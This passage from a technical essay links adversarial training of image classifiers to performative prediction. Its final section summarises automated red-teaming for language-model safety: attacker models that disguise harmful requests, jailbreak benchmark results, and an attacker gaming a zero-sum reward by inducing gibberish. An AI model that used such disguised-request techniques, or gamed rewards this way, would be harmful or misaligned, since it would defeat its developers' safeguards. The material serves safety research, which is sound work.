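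Pan's remedy is to reset the network to its averaged weights whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. When this was added to an improved single-step method, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training that also averages its weights (50.49%). Without the resets, two of four runs collapsed. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the reset was triggered in only one of the four runs, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

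Pan's measurements also show how easily a trainer could underestimate b. After the collapse, accuracy rose to 86% under three-step PGD, although ten-step PGD broke the network.

### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is slower than catastrophic overfitting and reduces robustness on unseen data. Robey and colleagues trained a network with ten-step PGD and measured its accuracy on test images during the run. Accuracy under PGD peaked at 46.7%, just after the first cut in the training step size, and fell to 39.9% by the end. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion regard this as a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting, because networks trained with GradAlign never collapsed but still lost a little test robustness in longer runs.

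Stability can't rule this out, because the map that training uses starts from the training images. The one-parameter example is enough to show the effect. Suppose inputs now vary, and yx averages 1 in the population but happens to average 1.2 in the training set. With r = 0.5, the stable model on the training set is θ = 0.7, while the lowest worst-case loss on new data is at 0.5. Training from θ = 0.1 with steps of 0.1 passes 0.5 after about ten steps:

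| θ | Worst-case loss on training data | Worst-case loss on new data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.065 | −0.045 |
| 0.5 | −0.225 | −0.125 |
| 0.7 | −0.245 | −0.105 |

The attack is exact throughout, and training converges to a stable model with the lowest worst-case loss on the training data. On the way, it passes the model that would do best on new data. Large networks can overfit in this way far more. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which big enough networks get almost no attacked training images wrong.

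The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network that did best on held-out images. Further training would have changed that network, so the trainer deliberately gives up some stability on the training data for robustness on new data.

### Should the attacker have a different goal?

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the attacker's objective. People want a classifier that makes few errors, but the trainer and the attacker both optimise cross-entropy instead. This is reasonable for the trainer because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so reducing it limits the error. The attacker, however, is maximising that upper bound, and a high upper bound doesn't guarantee a high error.

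Suppose a classifier has ten classes and an attacker can make one of two changes to an image. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Only the second causes a mistake, but an attacker that maximizes cross-entropy exactly chooses the first because its cross-entropy is higher (2.21 against 0.71).

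Their alternative attacker maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means the network misclassifies the image. The attack, called BETA, runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy on the altered images, so the two sides optimise different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

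As a way to test networks, BETA works well. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, with far fewer steps. As a way to train them, its main advantage is at the end of the run:

| Training attack | Under PGD, best checkpoint | Under PGD, last | Under APGD, best | Under APGD, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.7% | 39.9% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
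| BETA, 10 steps | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 50.0% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Ten-step BETA training is no better than PGD training with early stopping, but BETA keeps almost all of its robustness without it. The size of that gain is uncertain because the last PGD-trained network did better under APGD than under plain PGD. APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and it should be the stronger attack. I also find the proposed cause less convincing than the result.

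 The wrong objective weakens attacks on training and test images alike, so it doesn't by itself explain why the gap between the two widens.

Giving up the zero-sum game costs less than it might seem. A stable model may no longer have the lowest worst-case cross-entropy. But suppose that BETA is exact, so that it causes a mistake wherever one is possible. Each mistake has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, so for a stable model θₛ and any other model φ,

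0.693 × (robust error of θₛ) ≤ DPR(θₛ, θₛ) ≤ DPR(θₛ, φ) ≤ M(φ)

where M is the worst-case cross-entropy. The robust error of θₛ is therefore at most the lowest achievable M divided by 0.693, which is the same guarantee that the zero-sum game gave. What the trainer does lose is Danskin's theorem. The term that repeated gradient descent omits need not be zero any more, so a step may not lower any fixed objective.

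### Convergence without convexity

The contraction theorem of Perdomo and colleagues needs a strongly convex loss, which no deep network has. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, ask for less and get less. Let F(θ) again be the average gradient on the data that θ induces. They call a model δ-stationary performatively stable if

‖F(θ)‖² ≤ δ

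With δ = 0, this is the first-order stability of Anagnostides and colleagues, which doesn't exclude a much better model elsewhere.

Their proof follows what happens to the loss in each round:

1. A small gradient step lowers the loss on the current data by an amount that grows with ‖F(θ)‖².
2. The data then react. They move by at most ε times the length of the step, which can raise the loss by at most Lε times that length, where L is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data.
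3. The loss has a lower limit, so it can't keep falling. Over many rounds, F must on average be small enough for the second effect to offset the first.

In the simplest case, after T steps of size 1/√T, the average of ‖F(θ)‖² is at most

4(Δ + βσ²/2)/√T + 4Lε(σ + Lε)

Here Δ is how far the initial loss is above its lower bound, β limits how fast the gradient changes with θ, and σ measures the noise from small batches. Only the first part vanishes with more training. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the second part is 0.44 when σ = 1 and 0.04 when there is no noise, so larger batches can shrink it. The guarantee holds for any ε, but it is too weak to be useful when ε is large.

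Li and Wai also prove that several updates per deployment reduce the leftover error. Their theorem divides the step size by the number of updates, so the model moves no further between deployments than it would with a single update, and the extra updates mainly average out noise. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments in which extra steps on the same attack caused cycling.

The result is too pessimistic for an exact attack that responds smoothly to the model. In that case, F is the gradient of the worst-case loss, and by standard results for gradient descent on smooth functions, F shrinks to zero if the step sizes shrink suitably.

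### Do attacks on networks meet the conditions?

Neural networks mostly don't meet these conditions. The first requires the gradient to change smoothly with the parameters. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh can satisfy it, but those with ReLU don't. Wang, Ma and colleagues note that ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several values) also violate the exact assumptions of Danskin's theorem.

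The second is a finite sensitivity, which the attack itself can prevent. Liu and colleagues show that the most damaging input can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the parameters, so two almost identical networks can have gradients that differ by an amount proportional to r. Strictly speaking, no finite ε bounds such a jump.

The problem may be milder in practice than in the one-parameter example, where every input jumps at θ = 0. In a network, different images probably jump at different parameter values, and when one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images jumps, only a tiny share of the data moves. Over steps of realistic size, the data could still move at a bounded average rate, which a trainer could measure.

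A second version of Li and Wai's theorem replaces the earth mover's distance with total variation, roughly the share of the data that differs between two distributions. It also requires a bounded loss, and cross-entropy is unbounded. This version is usually less suitable for attacks. If a small change in the model shifts every image slightly, all of the data differ and the total variation distance is at its maximum. The attacker who is penalized for each change responds smoothly enough for the earlier theorem to apply, but fails this version's condition completely.

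### Sensitivity to predictions

Another way around non-convexity is to look at a network's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error is a strongly convex function of the *prediction*, however complicated the network that produced it. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore let the data depend on the prediction function f and require that

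χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²

The left-hand side is the chi-squared divergence, which compares how common each data point is under the two distributions. The right-hand side compares the two networks' outputs, averaged over the original data. Each round of full retraining then multiplies the distance between two prediction functions by at most

√(Cε) · B/γ

where B is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, γ is its strong convexity in the prediction, and C limits how much the induced data can neglect any part of the original data. If this factor is below 1 and averages of available prediction functions are also available, retraining converges to a unique stable classifier. Networks don't quite have that property, but for squared error, networks flexible enough to come close to the ideal predictions end up near the stable classifier if twice the factor is below 1.

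Attacks fail this test because the divergence is infinite when one distribution contains points that the other lacks, and an attack that moves images keeps creating new points. The example of Mofakhami and colleagues avoids this because rejected applicants redraw their features from the original population, so only the frequency of each kind of applicant changes. An attacker choosing at random from a fixed list of altered images could also avoid it, as long as every image on the list always had some probability of being chosen.

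The other reason is that attacks depend on the slope of the network's output with respect to its input (the input gradient), which can differ between two networks that agree closely on the original images. During catastrophic overfitting, the input gradients changed drastically within an epoch, but accuracy on the original images kept rising.

The theorem still fails if we go back to the earth mover's distance. Mofakhami and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has a single scale factor s between 1 and 3, and the best reply to s is 3.75/s. Retraining from 1.5 then alternates between 2.5 and 1.5 forever, and this can happen however small ε is.

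*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) defines sensitivity by how much a model's prediction errors differ between two induced distributions. This definition would suit attacks better because it ignores changes in the data that don't affect the errors. But the paper's theorem covers kernel methods, where the loss is convex in the parameters, so it doesn't extend to deep networks.

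### Measuring stability directly

One could directly test the stability of an adversarially trained network by attacking every training image once, freezing the results, and training other networks on them from several starting points. The largest improvement in loss would be a lower estimate of *a*. Pan's path comes close to this test, but the attack changes along the path.

Li and Wai come closer with a spam filter, a small tanh network trained on 4,601 emails. After each update, every email's features shift down the gradient of its spam score, as if all senders were trying to look legitimate. Li and Wai measured ‖F(θ)‖² during training and found that it fell close to zero at every shift strength they plotted together, from 0 to 100. They speculate that the strength mattered little because of how they modelled the shift, and leave the question to future work. The reason may be that a confident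 network's spam score has a gradient close to zero, so the emails hardly move.

This is evidence of first-order stability, and only for part of an attack, because lowering an email's score hurts the filter if the email is spam but helps it if the email is legitimate. Even when the gradient is small, another network might do better on the shifted emails.

Liu and colleagues measured gradients in CIFAR-10 networks under a real PGD attack. In the last 2,000 batches of training, the gradients were almost zero without an attack and grew with the attack radius. They take this as a sign that the network's parameters were still fluctuating. But they measured the gradient on single batches, where it can stay large even when the average gradient over all the data is zero. The network may therefore have been closer to first-order stability than it looked.

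A good robust network would probably be far from stable by the frozen-data test. Large networks can fit almost any fixed set of training images, and frozen attacks may even reveal the labels. If a robust network still misclassifies many of its own attacked training images, a new network trained on those images could easily reach a lower loss on them. This wouldn't mean that the robust network's worst-case loss could be lower, since without convexity the most robust model need not be stable. A collapsed FGSM network might well do better on the test if the test used FGSM.

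## Does the link survive when people or real attackers respond to the model?

The link survives only in part when people, rather than an attack algorithm, respond to the model. A gradient step on fresh data is still a step of repeated gradient descent, whoever produced the data. But the proof that a stable model is robust works only if the response does the most damage possible, and people who want a loan or a school place usually have other aims. Attackers in language-model training come closer to this worst case, and a defender there learns more from an attacker that keeps adapting than from a fixed set of attacks.

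### People who want a better decision

In strategic classification, a person with features x reports the features x̂ that give the highest value of

(benefit of the decision on x̂) − (cost of changing x to x̂)

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews the usual choices of benefit and cost. The benefit is either the model's score or a fixed reward for passing a threshold, and the cost often grows with the distance between x and x̂. Neither depends on the true label y, so an applicant who will repay and one who will default both try to look creditworthy. This makes the bank's prediction more accurate for the first applicant and less accurate for the second.

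Suppose that everyone in the one-parameter example wants a high score θx and pays (c/2)δ² for a change of δ. Everyone then adds θ/c to their input, whatever their label. Let q be the share of people with label +1 minus the share with label −1. Full retraining becomes

θ → m + qθ/c

and the performative risk is −mθ + (½ − q/c)θ². With m = 1 and c = 2:

| Share with label +1 | Stable θ | Its performative risk | Optimal θ | Its performative risk |
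| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.667 | −0.222 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 25% | 0.8 | −0.32 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 75% | 1.333 | −0.889 | 2 | −1 |

In the first row everyone has something to hide, and the numbers match those for the attack proportional to the gradient. At 50% the two groups' changes cancel out, and the best model is the same as if nobody responded. Training for the worst case would make θ too small here. At 75% most people's changes help the model, so raising θ to encourage them is beneficial, as it was for the bank in the coin example.

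The zero-sum proof assumed that no data could give a model a higher loss than the data it induces. In the last row, the stable model has a loss of −0.889 on the data it induces and a higher loss, −0.444, on data from people who don't respond, so the proof doesn't apply.

The proof applies again if the only people who respond are those whom a correct decision would hurt. Spammers are a plausible case, if ordinary senders keep writing as before. Suppose each spammer can change an email only within a fixed limit, and lowers the email's spam score as far as that limit allows. For the usual losses, this raises the filter's loss on that email as much as possible. Legitimate emails don't change, so the response is a worst-case attack on part of the data.

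Some responses also change the label. Podimata contrasts a student who games the admissions rule by switching schools to get a better class rank with one who studies more and becomes a better candidate. An adversarial distribution map always keeps the original label, so it would treat the extra studying as an attack. It also assumes that the attacker knows the model exactly, but people seldom know the full rule. Podimata notes that researchers haven't settled on a standard way to model what people do know about it.

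### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated version of such a response. They took 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted, and trained a logistic regression on ten features to predict default. Applicants could change three of these: their use of existing credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. Each applicant wanted a low predicted risk and paid ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for changes, which gives the response

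x′ = x − εθ

on those three features. The outcomes stayed as they were.

Full retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Repeated gradient descent did the same, but more slowly. In a version with two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one at a small ε, while retraining oscillated at a large ε. The theory poorly predicted the ε at which convergence would fail. With the regularisation used, γ is about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the contraction theorem covers only ε below about 0.027. Only one of the tested values, 0.01, met that condition. None met the stricter condition for repeated gradient descent, which still converged at the small values.

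The failure at large ε may be due more to the classifier than to strategic behaviour. Every applicant moves by the same vector, −εθ. An unpenalised intercept, a constant added to every score, could cancel this shift completely. The other parameters would then stay the same, and retraining would settle within two rounds for any ε. The loss that Perdomo and colleagues print has no separate intercept. An intercept does not help against a worst-case attack, which moves the two classes in opposite directions.

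A later experiment fits this explanation. Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025), in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, used the same kind of simulator but let the shifts add up over ten steps. The accuracy of a logistic regression trained only at the start fell from 71.5% to 63.2%. One retrained at every step stayed at 71.4%, as it would if retraining could undo each shift. Makowski and colleagues warn that retraining also changes the direction of the next shift, which makes the response harder to predict. Their retrained model also received the correct labels immediately, while a real bank may wait years to learn who defaults.

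### When the stable model is a poor one

A stable model can be much worse than the optimal one even when retraining converges without trouble. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, work out by how much in a simple case. The model predicts a single number z with loss ½(θ − z)², and z responds to θ in both its average and its spread:

- average: μ₀ + μθ
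- standard deviation: σ₀ + σθ

If only the average responds (σ = 0) and μ is below 1 in size, the stable model is also optimal. If the spread responds too, the stable model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by a fraction

σ²/(1 − μ)²

When μ₀ = 2, σ₀ = 1 and μ = σ = 0.5, the stable model is θ = 4. The data then have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, so the risk is 4.5. The optimal model is θ = 1, with a risk of 2.25. Its prediction is below the mean of the data, but its risk is lower because a lower prediction makes the data less spread out. Retraining doesn't find this model because each round fits a fixed dataset, whose spread doesn't depend on the prediction.

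In the coin example, the stable and optimal models differed because a coin's spread depends on its average, so the model changes the spread as well as the average.

Kabra and Patel also show that retraining on a fixed number of samples per round never fully converges. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0, a standard deviation of 1 and 100 samples per round, the average squared distance from the stable model levels off at about 0.013. Penalising the distance from the *previous* model, more heavily each round, removes this sampling error. For this loss, the penalty amounts to averaging over all past samples, which also stopped full retraining from cycling under attack. A different penalty, λθ²/2, moves the stable model to the optimal one if λ is chosen correctly (1.5 in the example above), but the right λ depends on the response, which the learner usually doesn't know.

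### What a worst-case assumption costs and protects

Even a hostile opponent usually wants particular errors rather than any error. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) gives the opponent a utility u(y, ŷ) that depends on the true class y and the predicted class ŷ. Someone who tampers with road signs may gain a lot if a car reads "stop" as "yield" and nothing if it confuses two parking signs. The trainer lists the utilities that seem plausible and trains against the worst opponent on the list. If the list includes every possible utility, the worst opponent is one who gains from any error, and the method is ordinary adversarial training.

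On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network had 93.1% accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training and 79.8% after adversarial training, a loss of 13.3 percentage points if no attacker appears. The adversarially trained network had 45.5% accuracy against an attacker who gains from any error. Against opponents who wanted one particular wrong class for each true class, it averaged 69.9%, ranging from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on the targets. When Ehrenberg and colleagues trained against the opponent's actual targets instead, accuracy against that opponent rose by at least six points on average across the whole range.

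Such precise knowledge is rare, so they also tried a vaguer assumption, that the opponent gains only from turning an animal into a vehicle or the reverse:

| Trained against | Unaltered images | Animal–vehicle opponent | Opponent who gains from any error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No one | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Animal–vehicle opponent | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Any error | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

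If the assumption is right, the narrower defence raises accuracy by about six points against the opponent and five points on unaltered images. If the opponent gains from any error, the defence lowers accuracy under attack by twelve points. For accuracy under attack alone, it is the better choice if the chance of this second kind of opponent is below about one in three. The opposite assumption, that attacks stay within animals or within vehicles, helped less. It added three points against an opponent of that kind and slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images, probably because worst-case attacks mostly take this form already.

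Guessing the opponent's goal wrongly can hurt performance. In the tests with one target per class, a network trained for one set of targets did worse against the most damaging other set than an adversarially trained network did. This held even when the trainer hedged by drawing the opponent at random during training.

The zero-sum proof also fails when the opponent wants to cause particular errors. Changes meant to make one model read "stop" as "yield" might make a second model read it as "speed limit", an error that the second model's own opponent has no reason to cause. So the data a model induces may no longer be the worst data for it. The proof would hold again if the trainer, like the opponent, counted only the errors the opponent wants, but few trainers would ignore all other errors.

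### When nobody knows how people will respond

A bank can also assume the worst case because it is unsure how people will respond, even if it doesn't think they mean it harm. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) start from a distribution map D that the learner believes is roughly right. They consider every map whose data stay close to D(θ) for each θ, and look for the model with the lowest risk under the worst of these maps. Two distributions count as close if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is at most ρ. If the true map is in this set, a model's true performative risk can't exceed its worst-case risk.

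One of their examples can be worked by hand. The loss is θz, and the learner assumes that z has a mean of 1 + θ and a standard deviation of 1. Setting ρ = 0.08 allows the mean to be wrong by up to 0.4. The ordinary optimum is θ = −0.5, which has a risk of −0.25 if the assumption is right and −0.05 in the worst case. The robust choice is θ = −0.3, which has a risk of −0.21 if the assumption is right and −0.09 in the worst case. Its risk is therefore 0.04 higher than the ordinary optimum's in the first case and 0.04 lower in the second.

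Xue and Sun found the same pattern in the credit-scoring simulation, where the learner assumed a sensitivity of 0.5 but the true value could be anywhere between 0 and 1. With a suitable ρ, the robust model had a lower worst-case risk than the ordinary optimum, and its advantage grew with the possible error in the assumed sensitivity. In a second test, the ordinary optimum was better when the assumed map was correct. Choosing ρ therefore means judging how much to trust the map. Whatever ρ is, the set also excludes any response that produces data impossible under the assumed map.

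This resembles adversarial training in that an imaginary opponent chooses the map. The opponent's options are centred on D(θ), so they change with the model. The zero-sum proof requires the options to be the same for every model, so it applies only if the learner's assumed map doesn't depend on θ.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) assume even less about the response in *Performative Learning Theory*. They study how well a model fitted to a sample will do on the whole population when both may react to its predictions. A response can be self-negating, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there, which makes the prediction false. The worst such response turns learning into a min-max problem, as an attack does. A self-fulfilling response moves the data to suit the model, which gives a min-min problem. The worst combination is a sample that fulfils the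 predictions and a population that negates them. For example, a routing app might look excellent in a trial in San Francisco but fail across the rest of the Bay Area.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bound with German employment records for 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, in a setting where a model would decide who gets job training. Within two weeks, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature. With 95% confidence, the model's loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most 0.3, and 0.29 of that comes from the 3% who changed. This margin is large, since guessing 50–50 for everyone would give a loss of only 0.69. The bound grows with the number of people who respond, so an agency that helps more job seekers can guarantee less about its predictions. Rodemann and colleagues call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning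 from it. However, the bound assumes the worst case, and people who find work through a training course are not trying to make the model's predictions fail.

### Fixed and adapting attackers in language-model training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, even disguised ones. They can train the model, the defender, on a fixed set of disguised requests, or train a second model, the attacker, to produce new ones as the defender improves. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request, then answers the rewritten version, and a separate judge model scores the result. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, apart from extra rewards for format and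 for keeping the original meaning. The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything.

These results are for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. Both training methods mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of its answers.

| Measure | Original model | Fixed attacks | Adapting attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
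| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful answers, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Answers to harmless requests that look suspicious | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Win rate in a test of general answers | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Training against the adapting attacker produced the safer model on three of the four sets of disguised requests and made no real difference on the fourth. It also led to about two more refusals per hundred harmless requests. The model trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect on those attacks, but this did not carry over to other benchmarks. In the terms used earlier, its slack *a* was close to zero and its slack *b* was large, as with the networks that overfitted to a weak image attack.

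The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of adaptation. Self-play generated about 50% more training samples, and the model also practised attacking, which may have taught it something about defence. Liu and colleagues also tested their models against three other methods that adapt to the model under attack. The 14B model's failure rate fell from 76% to 66% under the strongest method and by between a third and a half under the other two. But those figures compare it with the original model, so they don't show how a defender trained on fixed attacks would have done.

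Liu and colleagues also use the zero-sum game to prove a safety guarantee. Suppose a plain refusal always scores zero and a harmful answer scores below zero. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's average score must be at least zero, because it could always refuse. If any request led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to that request. So every answer scores at least zero and is safe according to the judge. Like the proof that stability implies robustness, this proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one is hard in practice.

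Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against training the attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. An attacker rewarded whenever the defender loses can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor harmful. They instead reward the attacker for getting a compliant answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one, so gibberish gets no reward. They report that the resulting defender is more helpful and harder to attack. Like training against an opponent's actual goals, this method gives up the zero-sum guarantee, because the two players' rewards are no longer exact opposites.

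A defender that adapts to new attacks may forget how to resist old ones. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, measure forgetting as the rise in old attacks' success rate when replayed against the current defender. They describe how an attacker settles on a few successful strategies, and the defender learns to resist those but becomes less resistant to earlier ones. This is similar to the cycling of full retraining, though here the defender updates only once per round. To counter forgetting, they store successful attacks and mix some into each new batch, mostly those that still seem dangerous. They report better robustness to unfamiliar attacks, with general abilities preserved.

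The methods differ in how far the defender moves before it sees new attacks, which suggests a comparison with the procedures of performative prediction. The last column is an interpretation that the papers do not make themselves. It includes *MAGIC* (2026), which freezes the attacker while it trains the defender towards a best response, then does the reverse.

| Method | What the defender trains on | Closest procedure |
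| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed attacks | The same attacks throughout | Ordinary training on a constant map |
| *MAGIC* | New requests from a frozen attacker | Full retraining, if each phase is long |
| Self-RedTeam | Fresh attacks from the current model | Repeated gradient descent |
| Paulus and colleagues | Fresh attacks from a running average of past attackers | Gradient steps with slightly old attacks |
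| Yu and colleagues | Fresh and stored attacks, one update per round | Gradient steps with some accumulated data |

None of these matches is exact. The guarantee for accumulated data requires the trainer to keep every past attack and weight them all equally, while Yu and colleagues favour the dangerous ones and delete those that seem harmless. Most of the attackers also carry their weights over from one round to the next, so analysing them requires the stateful version of performative prediction. Self-RedTeam avoids this problem because a single set of parameters produces both the attacks and the answers, so the data depend only on the current model. But each update also trains those parameters to attack better, so it isn't simply a gradient step on the defender's loss.
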